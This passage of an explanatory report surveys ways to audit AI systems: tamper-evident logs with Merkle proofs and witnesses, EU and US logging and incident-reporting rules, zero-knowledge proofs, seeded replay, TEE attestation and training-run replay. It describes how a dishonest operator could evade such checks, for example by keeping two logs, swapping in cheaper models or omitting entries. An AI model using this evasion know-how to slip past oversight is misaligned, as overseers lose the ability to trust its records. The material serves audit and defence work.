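METR is now investigating the incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. But METR did not observe the incidents itself and depends mainly on records that Anthropic kept. It can challenge the company's interpretation of a transcript more easily than it can discover that a transcript is missing.

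A user can save her own prompts and answers. If the company later produced a different transcript, she would know, but she would have trouble convincing anyone else, because she could have edited her copy. A voter whose printout is wrong has the same trouble convincing others. The user also can't tell from the text alone which model answered her or what instructions the company added to her prompt.

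A person who approves an action before it happens comes closest to a voter reading her ballot, because she can compare the proposed action with what she wanted. But people may approve few actions this way. According to Anthropic, in the automatic mode of Claude Code, a programming agent, a classifier checks proposed actions that the user has not already allowed, and the user gets to decide only after the classifier has blocked three in a row.

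Approval is also weak evidence if people click without reading, just as many voters in Ann Arbor put their ballots in the scanner without looking at them. The person must see the exact command the computer will run. If she sees only the agent's summary, the system has the same flaw as a ballot that has text for the voter and a barcode for the scanner.

### What the law requires

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them because the technical standards were late. They now start in December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and in August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

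The main article, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain. They must cover events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. Only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, has a detailed minimum list: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

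Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months may be too short, because Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the transcript.

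ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* lets authorities obtain the logs by making a reasoned request, but requires them to treat the logs as confidential. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market regulator for documents. These provisions do not give the public access to the logs.

Three American states have laws about the developers of the most advanced models, and these focus on reports rather than logs. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, all three require large developers to adopt a safety framework, publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

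| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | State regulators |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |

Incident reports can be brief. According to IRMI, New York asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain-language description and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, so someone with an independent record can use it to make a report.

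Illinois also requires regular summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Skadden says the developer has 30 days to publish the redacted audit report and must keep the original for the life of the model plus five years. The public will see less of the incident reports. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, says some would be exempt from disclosure and describes an anonymised summary from 2028.

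These deadlines do little about incidents the developer has missed. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that overlooks an intrusion for seven months can therefore still report it on time.

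## What does a commitment to AI logs, weights or training data settle?

A published commitment shows whether a record has changed since publication. If a company publishes a fingerprint of its logs in March, auditors can detect any later edits in the version they receive in June. This requires few resources even for millions of records, and it can give a user evidence about her own conversation that a saved copy can't provide. But a commitment can't show that the record was true, that the company logged everything, or that the model named in an entry produced the answer.

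### From voting machines to website certificates

In March 2006 a candidate for judge in Webb County, Texas, did worse on touchscreen machines than on paper ballots and contested the result. Sandler and Wallach examined the machines' event logs and report in *Casting Votes in the Auditorium* that one log began at about 3:30 p.m., although the polls had opened at around 7 a.m. Poll workers might have started the machine late, or someone might have wiped it after a day of voting. Other machines dated their votes to the day before the election. Some of those had wrong clocks, but others had the right date and had probably added test votes to the official count. Nobody could be sure, because each machine kept the only copy of its log.

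Sandler and Wallach's solution was to connect the machines in a polling place. Each machine signs every event, adds the hashes of earlier events (including those from other machines) and sends the result to all the others. The machines also forward what they receive, so a machine that sends conflicting histories to two neighbours is soon detected. If a machine breaks, the others still have its encrypted votes. STAR-Vote, whose design Wallach later led, also keeps copies on every terminal.

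An AI company usually keeps its own log, and no one else keeps records linked to it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, address this harder case, in which nobody trusts the keeper. A hash chain works badly here because an auditor who wants to check one old entry has to go through every later one. They instead use a Merkle tree that grows with the log. They also insist on regular audits, because a keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

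Certificate Transparency uses almost the same tree for website certificates. A browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site of, say, a bank. If an organisation that issues certificates, called a certification authority, makes a mistake or is hacked, a thief might obtain a certificate in the bank's name. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs to which authorities submit their certificates. The log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. The bank can then watch the logs for certificates it never ordered. This makes it hard to use a false certificate unnoticed, although it does not prevent one from being issued.

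### A million records and twenty hashes

Suppose an AI company logs 1,048,576 answers in a day and publishes the root of their Merkle tree. Alice wants to know whether the log contains her conversation. The company sends her an *inclusion proof*, which works like the three-value proof for a set of eight records. Each value she combines with her record's hash doubles the number of records the result covers, so she needs 20 hashes to reach the root (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

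With SHA-256, each value takes 32 bytes, so the whole proof takes 640 bytes. A hash chain of the same length would require about half a million values on average, or roughly 17 megabytes.

An inclusion proof applies to one version of the log, while a *consistency proof* shows that a later version only added entries to an earlier one. Suppose the log held 524,288 records at noon, with root *A*, and 1,048,576 at midnight, with root *B*. The noon log is now the left half of the tree. The company supplies *C*, the root of the right half, and anyone can check that H(*A*, *C*) = *B*. If the company had altered a record from before noon, the left half would no longer have root *A* and the check would fail. Other sizes can need more values, but never more than 21 for a log of this length.

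### Catching an operator who keeps two logs

A dishonest company can pass both tests by keeping two logs. It shows Alice a log that contains her conversation and shows the regulator one that does not. Each log is consistent with its own earlier versions. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each certificate log as a trusted third party.

Outside witnesses can remove much of the need for that trust. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes how this works for a small public directory of encryption keys. Before the operator publishes a new root, it sends the root to several witnesses. Each witness stores the last root it signed for that log and signs the new one only after checking a proof that the two are consistent. Users' software accepts a root only if two of three named witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs drawn from those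 three share a member, so an operator with two logs would need at least one witness to cheat by signing roots from both.

The number of signatures matters. If users accept signatures from any three of ten witnesses, the operator could show one log to three witnesses and a different log to the other seven. Monitors would then have to see at least eight signatures to be sure of an overlap with the users' three witnesses.

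Witnesses take few resources to run because they do not check the contents of log entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out that a witness for a log of device software cannot determine whether the software is legitimate. A witness would also sign the root of a log of a million invented transcripts. The article reports 15 dedicated witness devices held by different custodians, but the network comes from a single team, Google's TrustFabric. A fault in the shared design could therefore affect all 15 devices, much as a flaw in shared software could compromise a whole group of election trustees.

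The software that checks the proofs can also be wrong. *The Agent Record* (Maintainer, 2026), an anonymous proposal for witnessed logs of AI agents, lists mistakes that reviews found in its own checking program. The program had accepted a public key that arrived in the same file as the signature, so a forger could invent a history, sign it with a new key and send both. An arithmetic error also made it possible to forge inclusion and consistency proofs in logs with more than about four billion entries. The project has fixed these faults, but as of August 2026 nobody had independently rewritten the program from its published description. Jamroga and colleagues rely on that kind of independent rewriting as the safeguard for election software.

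### What goes into the commitment

The method is the same for every kind of AI system log, but the developer has to hash different things.

| Object | What the developer hashes | What the commitment can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every file of the model | Whether this is the same file that testers examined | Whether the company is running it |
| Dataset and training recipe | The data files, code and settings | Whether anyone changed them after the commitment | Whether the training run used them |
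| Training checkpoints | Intermediate copies of the weights, in order | Whether anyone replaced one later | Whether the recipe leads from one to the next |
| One inference | The model's fingerprint, the settings, the input and the output | Whether anyone edited the exchange afterwards | Whether that model produced the output |

A fingerprint of a model's weights identifies the exact file, not how the model behaves. Companies often round weights to save memory. The rounded model may give nearly the same answers, but its fingerprint is different, so each version needs its own entry. An inclusion proof also doesn't show which version is the latest. Valsorda notes the same limit for the keys in the directory.

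A developer should commit to its datasets and all its checkpoints before the auditor picks a stretch of training to examine, as with the ballot records in a risk-limiting audit. Otherwise the developer could prepare only that stretch.

An inference record has parts that different people may see. The settings may include instructions that the company adds to every prompt and wants to keep secret. One solution is to commit to each part separately and then hash the results together:

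*c* = H(*c*_model, *c*_settings, *c*_input, *c*_output)

The company signs *c* and gives it to Alice as a receipt. It opens the last two parts to her and all four to an auditor. A saved transcript alone proves little, but the receipt shows that the company signed that version.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes a similar record for hospitals and financial firms. Each record has a fixed number of hashes, of items such as the input, output and configuration, and a signature over all of them. The fixed size protects privacy, since an unusually long record might reveal that a patient had a scan. Kao proves a property called "non-equivocation", which means only that two different sequences of records cannot end in the same hash. A company could still keep two sequences with different final hashes, so the design needs witnesses too.

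### Tools and proposals

Model signing is the simplest of the current methods. The publisher signs a list of the model files' fingerprints, and anyone who downloads the model can check the files against that list. The check detects swapped or damaged files but doesn't show how the publisher trained the model.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to training. Developers usually describe their own models, and nobody can check those descriptions. With AIBoMGen, the developer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings, and the platform runs the training and writes the description itself. It hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment and signs the whole list. The hashing, recording and signing took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

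Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record, and the platform supports only two kinds of fairly simple task. The tests used one computer with a consumer graphics card, so they provide little evidence about how the platform would handle a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Everyone must also trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a consumer protection agency could back it, which would make the record independent of the developer. If a developer ran the platform in-house, others would have to trust the developer's own record. Either way, the platform will accept a deliberately poisoned dataset if its format is valid.

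For models in use, *Inference Receipts* (2026), from the company Invariant Systems, describes records called receipts that cover the model's identity, settings and output. The receipts added less than 0.006% to the running time, even with a separate one for each token (word fragment) the model produced. The checker detected all 1,200 tampering attempts.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small program library that links an AI system's conclusion to the documents, data and human approvals behind it, and stores these steps in a hash chain. Recording an event takes 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 without the chain. The added delay is negligible because a single step by a model usually takes tens of milliseconds or more. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event, and the library detected the change every time.

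These perfect scores show that the software works as designed, but the tests used easy attacks. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could still recompute the whole chain, and leaves for future work the remedy of publishing the latest hash somewhere outside that person's control. Without that step, AuditWeave protects a company against careless or low-level tampering, but the company could still alter its own records without outsiders being able to tell.

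*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) makes outside publication part of the design. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards but has not adopted the draft. It explains how to combine existing standards for signatures, public logs and secure hardware. It defines no new cryptography and leaves the details to each industry. Kamimura suggests publishing roots at regular intervals, perhaps hourly or daily, through timestamping services or public blockchains. The interval matters because the company can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last publication.

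### False entries and missing ones

All these tools rely on the logging software to write accurate entries, an assumption that *Inference Receipts* states openly. A commitment preserves an entry that was false from the start, as with the logs that Dai and colleagues falsified. A company could answer Alice with a cheap model and put an expensive model's fingerprint on her receipt. Her inclusion proof would be valid and every witness would sign. An auditor would need evidence about the computation itself to detect the switch.

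Missing entries are harder still to detect. Merkle proofs expose the removal of an entry that was already under a published root, and a gap in the record numbers exposes an entry that received a number and then vanished. Neither method exposes an event that the company never logged, because the event never received a number and its absence leaves no gap. Kamimura's claim that Merkle proofs and numbered records let auditors verify that they have received everything is therefore too strong.

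Receipts help if someone outside the company holds them. According to Maintainer, if an event has a signed receipt but never appears in the log, the receipt is evidence of omission that anyone can publish. But a company that wants to hide a conversation can choose not to issue a receipt for it.

Certificate Transparency has a better solution, which is for browsers to reject any certificate without proof of logging, so that the authorities have to log them all. An AI model's output, however, is just as useful without such proof. The rule could still work for some actions, since a bank or a mail gateway could refuse any agent's request that lacks a log entry. It would not cover training runs or internal tests, which need nobody else's cooperation. Website owners can also monitor certificate logs, because they know which certificates they ordered. Users can look for their own conversations in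 the same way, but outsiders don't know how many experiments a company ran, so they can't tell whether any are missing from its log.

### Deleting content from a permanent log

A log that nobody can edit seems to conflict with laws that entitle people to have their data erased, such as Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The usual workaround is to keep the conversations out of the log. Kamimura recommends logging only hashes and storing the content in a separate system, where the company can delete it.

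An ordinary hash does not hide content that is easy to guess, such as a patient number with a one-word diagnosis. Valsorda faced this problem with email addresses and replaced the ordinary hash with one that only the directory's operator can compute. For most AI logs, it is simpler to add a *salt*, a new random number for each record, like the one Ann added to her secret prediction.

To delete a record, the company erases both the content and the salt. The hash stays in the tree, so all the other proofs still work, but nobody can connect it with any text. If the company erased only the content, someone who had the salt could still test guesses against the hash. The company can instead encrypt the content and later destroy the key, which also makes forgotten backups unreadable. If many records share a key, destroying it makes them all unreadable. Neither method hides the number of entries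 or their times, which might show how often a clinic consulted a model.

Deletion also destroys evidence. The log still shows that the company recorded something at a certain time, but the company can no longer prove what it was, even to defend itself. Valsorda warns that losing the original content looks the same as refusing to reveal it, so a company could delete an incriminating transcript and blame its privacy policy. Evidence can also be lost through honest deletion. If Anthropic had deleted the transcript of its January intrusion after six months, a root published in January would have been intact, but there would have been no transcript to check against it.

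If Alice keeps her transcript and its salt, she can still prove what the record said after the company erases its copy. The company can also log the date and reason for each deletion, so that a sudden increase in deletions before an audit would stand out.

Crosby and Wallach offer a stronger method called *safe deletion*. Whoever records an event can label it as important, and every branch of the tree that contains an important event also carries the label. The keeper can then discard unlabelled branches and prove that they contained nothing labelled important. The method relies on events being labelled correctly from the start. An AI company would label its own events, and it may not recognise an important one for months. A mechanical rule would be safer, such as labelling every run in which a model connects to an outside network.

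## How can an auditor check a model's answer without seeing the model?

A company can prove the calculation mathematically, let an auditor test a random sample of answers, or run the model on a secure chip that certifies which program is running. Mathematical proofs require the least trust, but most are far too slow to produce for every answer. Random checks take little computation and work well against a company that often substitutes a cheaper model. Secure chips are fast enough for everyday use, but the company being audited usually keeps them in its own building.

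Substitution is a real problem. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the original weights. Some faults are unintentional, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

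| Route | What it can show | What the auditor has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model gave this answer | The mathematics and the proving software | Often hundreds of times the work of answering |
| Random checks | The company usually runs the model it claims | That the company cannot recognise a check | Small, because auditors check few answers |
| Trusted execution environment | A particular program ran on a genuine chip | The chip's maker and whoever guards the chip | Moderate, but on every answer |

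### Proving a multiplication

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Each entry in the result is a sum of products. Suppose the model multiplies the inputs 2, 3, 1 and 4 by the weights 5, 1, 2 and 3, and adds the results: 10 + 3 + 2 + 12 = 27. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the usual way to prove such a total, the *sumcheck protocol*:

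1. The company splits each list in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its partner in the second. The inputs become 2 − *x* and 3 + *x*, and the weights become 5 − 3*x* and 1 + 2*x*. Setting *x* to 0 gives the first half of each list, and setting it to 1 gives the second.
2. The company multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products and sends the resulting formula, 5*x*² − 4*x* + 13.
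3. The checker adds the formula's values at 0 and 1. They are 13 and 14, which make 27 as claimed.
4. The checker picks a random *x*, say 3, where the formula gives 46. The inputs are now −1 and 6 and the weights −4 and 7, so the company has to prove that (−1 × −4) + (6 × 7) = 46. The sum has shrunk from four terms to two.
5. Another round leaves one input and one weight. The company opens its commitments to show that these values are correct, and the checker multiplies them.

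If the company claimed 28, it would have to send a false formula, which could match the true one at no more than two values of *x*. In real proofs, *x* comes from an enormous range, so a false formula almost never passes the check. A sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds, and additional random values keep the weights secret.

Between multiplications, the model applies functions that would take many additions and multiplications to express. The company and the checker agree on a table of valid input–output pairs for these functions, and the company proves that every pair it used is in the table. If the function turns negative numbers into zero, the table contains (−1, 0) but not (−1, 1).

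One method checks many pairs at once by giving each a number. Suppose the company used the pair numbered 3 twice and the pair numbered 5 once. For a random *x*, 1/(*x* − 3) + 1/(*x* − 3) + 1/(*x* − 5) must equal 2/(*x* − 3) + 1/(*x* − 5). The right-hand side may include only pairs from the table, so an invalid pair on the left has no matching term on the right.

### What a proof costs

Checking a proof usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. Producing one is much harder because the company has to redo the calculation in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips do not handle well, and commit to every intermediate value.

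| System | Model size | Speed of proving | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One Nvidia A100 |
| DeepProve | 270 million weights (Gemma 3) | 86 tokens a minute | A server's ordinary processors |
| Attestable | 31 billion weights (Gemma 4) | 53 tokens a second | One Nvidia H100 |

A model produces one new token per pass. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one pass at a time with zkLLM would take about 18 days. DeepProve avoids much of that work by proving the whole answer at once.

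Xia and colleagues also ran some of the systems. With a model of 7 billion weights, zkLLM took 249 times as long to prove one layer as the chip needed to compute it. They found that the version they tested still accepted a proof after someone had changed the weights, so a proof from that version could not show which model had run. Somebody therefore has to review the proving software too, as outside researchers did with Swiss Post's voting system.

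The figure of 53 tokens a second comes from Attestable, an Israeli company founded in 2025. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* (August 2026), the system's proof covers the non-linear steps in floating point, the arithmetic that models normally use, but the system first rounds the numbers in every matrix multiplication to 8-bit integers. The proof therefore shows that a rounded version of Gemma 4 gave the answer, not the original that a customer may have paid for.

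The system handles up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 accepts. It reaches 77 tokens a second when it processes four shorter texts at once. The proofs are 4 to 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks one in less than a second. The speed is impressive, but a method for people who trust nobody should be open to inspection. noze points out that Attestable had not named its proof system or given the total time for a proof, and that nobody outside could rerun the tests.

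Each proof covers one declared calculation and nothing else the company ran. Attestable's chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, overstated this when he told CTech that "we mathematically prove what everyone does" (*RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*). A valid proof can also mislead. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a company chooses the weights so that a huge model does no more than a tiny one could. The proof is still valid because the company did run those weights. To rule this out, the auditor has to know that the committed weights are the ones testers examined.

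### Why the same model gives different answers

Checking an answer by rerunning the model, instead of using a proof, is difficult because honest runs often differ. Computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

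In a data centre, the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests the chip is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different answers.

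Special software can remove these differences if everyone uses the same chips and programs, and the auditor can then require an exact match. Most companies' setups vary too much for that, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept.

### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

Chatbots also add randomness on purpose. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number, the seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce it. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, uses this to narrow down the honest answers:

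1. The company and the auditor agree on the weights, the precision, the seed and the *temperature*, which sets the amount of noise.
2. The company generates its answer in the usual way.
3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. This is faster than writing the answer, because the copy can process all the tokens together.
4. At each position, the auditor adds the same noise to the copy's scores and subtracts the total for the company's token from the highest total. If the copy gives "Paris" 9.1 and "France" 9.0, and the company chose "France", the divergence is 0.1. It would be 7 for a token with a total of 2.1, and it is zero when both choose the same token.
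5. The auditor caps extreme values, averages the divergences over many tokens and compares the result with a limit set from honest runs.

More than 98% of tokens match in honest runs, so a dishonest company can alter little of the output without being detected. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion weights. Within 300 tokens, Token-DiFR detected models compressed from 16 to 4 bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers counted only detection thresholds that would falsely accuse at most 1% of honest batches.

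Smaller changes took more evidence to detect. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The standard score could not reliably detect a slightly raised temperature in the largest model when the honest runs came from several types of chip.

Without a shared seed, an auditor can only check whether an answer is about as likely as it should be, and a company can adjust the temperature of a compressed model until the average looks right. This adjustment defeated the simpler test but not Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed.

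A related method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The company sends a compressed sample of the model's internal values with its answer, and the auditor compares it with the trusted copy's values. But the method does not check how the company chose the words, so the company could write any text and then run the correct model over it to get valid values.

Both methods require the auditor to have the model's weights, so they suit a company checking its own servers or customers of an openly published model. For a secret model, someone the company trusts would have to hold a copy of the weights.

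### Recognising a model from outside

Bruckner's method doesn't require access to the model's weights. The auditor asks the model for one-word answers to simple requests, such as a random number from 1 to 100, in four languages. Models are bad at producing random answers, and the answers they give most often differ from model to model. The auditor compares the pattern of answers with that from a source she trusts, usually the developer's own service.

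Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for less than $35. The method had an error rate of 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 questions. Both rates are for the setting where it wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts others. They are low enough to choose which resellers to investigate, but too high to prove wrongdoing by any one of them. The method also cannot check the developer, because the developer's own answers serve as the reference.

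### Posing as a customer

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose a way for an auditor to test a secret model without holding a copy:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the full-precision weights.
2. With every answer, it sends a commitment to the scores behind each choice. This takes at most about a kilobyte of storage per token, and the company can delete the scores later if nobody asks for an audit.
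3. The auditor sends questions like any other customer. Once she has an answer, she identifies herself and demands a proof.
4. The company runs the full-precision model and forces it to make the same choices as in the original answer. Otherwise one small rounding difference could send it down another path.
5. The company proves how far the committed scores are from the full-precision ones. The auditor flags the answer if too many positions differ by a large amount.

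The difference at each position is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two versions' predictions match. If one version gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and the other gives 75% and 25%, the difference is 0.15. With Llama 3, differences above 0.1 occurred at 0.017% of positions in honest 16-bit runs, 1.7% in 8-bit runs and 11% when a much smaller Llama replaced the model.

A single check often misses compression. It flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from models compressed to 8 bits, depending on the model and the type of question, and between 42% and 99% of answers from a substitute model. Repeated checks make cheating more likely to be caught. If a company cheats on 10% of its answers and each check has a 1% chance of detecting a cheated answer, the chance of catching the company at least once in 3,000 checks is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

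To avoid false accusations, Guo and colleagues would ignore up to three flagged answers a day. That lowers the chance of catching a cheating company on a given day to about 35%, but the auditor would almost certainly catch a company that cheated at the same rate for a month.

Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, but the company has to produce so few proofs that its service slows by 1% or less. Guo and colleagues' prototype relies on trusted hardware because it runs the proof in a protected area of an Intel processor, though they say the method itself does not. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the hardware, but they did not measure the overhead.

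### Opening a random path

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking a small part of the calculation behind an answer. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum.

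1. After training, the company publishes the root of a Merkle tree of its weights.
2. When it answers a question, it also commits to the *trace*, the list of every neuron's value.
3. The auditor sends a random number that selects a path. The path starts at one output neuron, moves to a random neuron that feeds into it, and continues back to the input.
4. The company opens the value of each neuron on the path, along with the values and weights that feed into it.
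5. The auditor recomputes each of these neurons. If the incoming values are 2 and 1 and the weights are 3 and −4, the sum is 2. Should the trace give 5 for that neuron, and the fixed function leave positive numbers unchanged, the auditor rejects the answer.

Checking random neurons would be less reliable than checking a path, because two models may differ mainly in their later layers. A path always includes those layers and ends at the question, which the company cannot change.

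Anchuri and colleagues report that their method cuts proof time from minutes to milliseconds. It distinguished different models on every path they tested in an image classifier and in Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They also tried to forge traces that would pass, for example by adjusting the internal values to fit a false answer, but failed on millions of paths.

That is good evidence that a company didn't simply run a cheaper model, but it doesn't rule out every forgery. If a company could confine its cheating to one neuron in a layer of 4,000, each random path would have a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding it, and the auditor would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that protecting language models against arbitrary cheating is an open problem.

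The auditor does not need a copy of the model, but she sees the weights along each path. Thousands of audits would reveal more and more of them, so a company with valuable weights may prefer a slower method that keeps them hidden.

### Letting a chip vouch for the program

A trusted execution environment replaces the proof with a signed statement from a chip, called an *attestation*:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
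2. The chip loads the program into a protected area and computes its hash. It is designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens there.
3. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so the company cannot reuse an old statement.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the program's hash.
5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program that experts have reviewed.

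If that program accepts only weights that match a published fingerprint, the auditor learns which model answered without seeing it. But the signature shows only which program ran, so someone still has to read the program and confirm that it does what the company claims.

Companies already use this technology. According to noze, Google's Private AI Compute handles requests in protected areas of AMD processors and runs its models on a secure version of Google's own AI chips. Each machine gets its credentials only after its attestation matches Google's "internal reference values". This protects the service from a tampered machine, but an outsider would need those values to check Google. Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a similar scheme in June 2025 and described it as an early research sketch.

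Guo and colleagues put the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 at about 20%. That is far less than the slowdown from producing a proof for every answer, although a company using other chips might have to rebuild its systems.

The main weakness is physical access. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas, using software that measures timing or power use, or equipment attached to the wires between processor and memory. Anyone who obtains a signing key can produce a false attestation for any program. Nvidia says the H100's protection does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks", which is reasonable when a customer rents a machine from a cloud company it trusts. In an audit, however, the suspect may own the machine and have months alone with it. The chips then need guards, seals and cameras, as stored ballots do. A flaw in the chip's design could also cause every machine of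 that type to give the same false assurance.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes to limit the damage by giving the customer an answer immediately, based on the chip's attestation, and requiring the company to provide zero-knowledge proofs later for a random selection of answers. In simulations, this kept 99% of the speed of an ordinary service and added about seven cents per query. That is a large increase, since a 1,000-token answer costs less than a cent at a few dollars per million tokens.

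### Committing before the check

As in a cast-or-challenge test, several of these methods make the company commit before it knows what the auditor will check.

| Method | What the company fixes first | What the auditor chooses afterwards | Who needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights and intermediate values | Random numbers within the proof | Only the company |
| Token-DiFR | The answer, for an agreed seed | Which answers to replay | The company and the auditor |
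| IMMACULATE | The weights and the scores behind the answer | Whether to demand a proof | Only the company |
| Random path | The weights and the trace | Which path to open | The company, though the auditor sees part of them |
| Trusted execution environment | The program | Nothing that tests the calculation | Only the company, inside the chip |

IMMACULATE is the closest match to challenging a ballot. The company commits to its scores while it cannot tell the auditor from any other customer, and opening those commitments exposes no real user's conversation. A paid auditor can also send thousands of questions a day, whereas few voters would challenge a ballot.

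Opening a random path is more like a risk-limiting audit, because the auditor inspects a random part of a record that is already fixed. With Token-DiFR, the customer should choose the seed, because a company that could pick it after writing the answer might search for one that made a false answer look right.

The check also has to be unpredictable. At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so Token-DiFR needs no seed and anyone with an open model's weights can use it today. But most customers want some randomness, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could run the full model only when the temperature is zero.

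An auditor who poses as a customer tests only the answers to her own questions, so she would not notice if the company gave a different model to one particular user. To detect this, that user would have to demand a proof herself, or the company would have to supply one with every answer.

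## How can an auditor check a training run, and know that none was left out?

An auditor can check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. In tests on language models, methods of this kind added 11% to 36% to the work of training. Establishing that a company declared every run is much harder, because the auditor has to account for every chip that could have done the work. With a good account, the auditor can rule out a very large hidden run at a known site, but the account is weaker evidence against smaller runs and doesn't cover chips that nobody counted.

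### Why not just test the finished model?

Tests of a finished model can miss tampering. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier honestly, then again with updates altered so that it would mislabel ten chosen images. The tampered model mislabelled all ten, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Tests also can't show how much computing a run used, and some rules depend on that. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if training it took more than about 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that regulators rely on developers to report this figure.

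### Replaying part of a run

Training consists of many small steps that anyone with the right inputs can repeat. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, currently 2. For the input 3, the correct answer is 9, but the model gives 6. The *gradient* measures how the error changes as the weight changes. For the squared error, it is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18. If the recipe is to subtract 0.01 times the gradient from the weight, the new weight is 2.18. A real run does this for billions of weights, perhaps a million times.

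An audit by replay works like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the recipe, which includes the code, the settings and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints and commits to them in order.
3. Once the commitments are final, the auditor picks random segments between checkpoints.
4. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

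If the starting weights are genuine but the final weights did not come from the recipe, at least one segment must be false, but the auditor still has to pick a false segment to check.

Su and colleagues describe an early version called proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps the intermediate weights and the order of the data so that a verifier can repeat selected updates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version for treaties, drawing on Shavit (2023). A verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a data centre that every side trusts not to leak that work.

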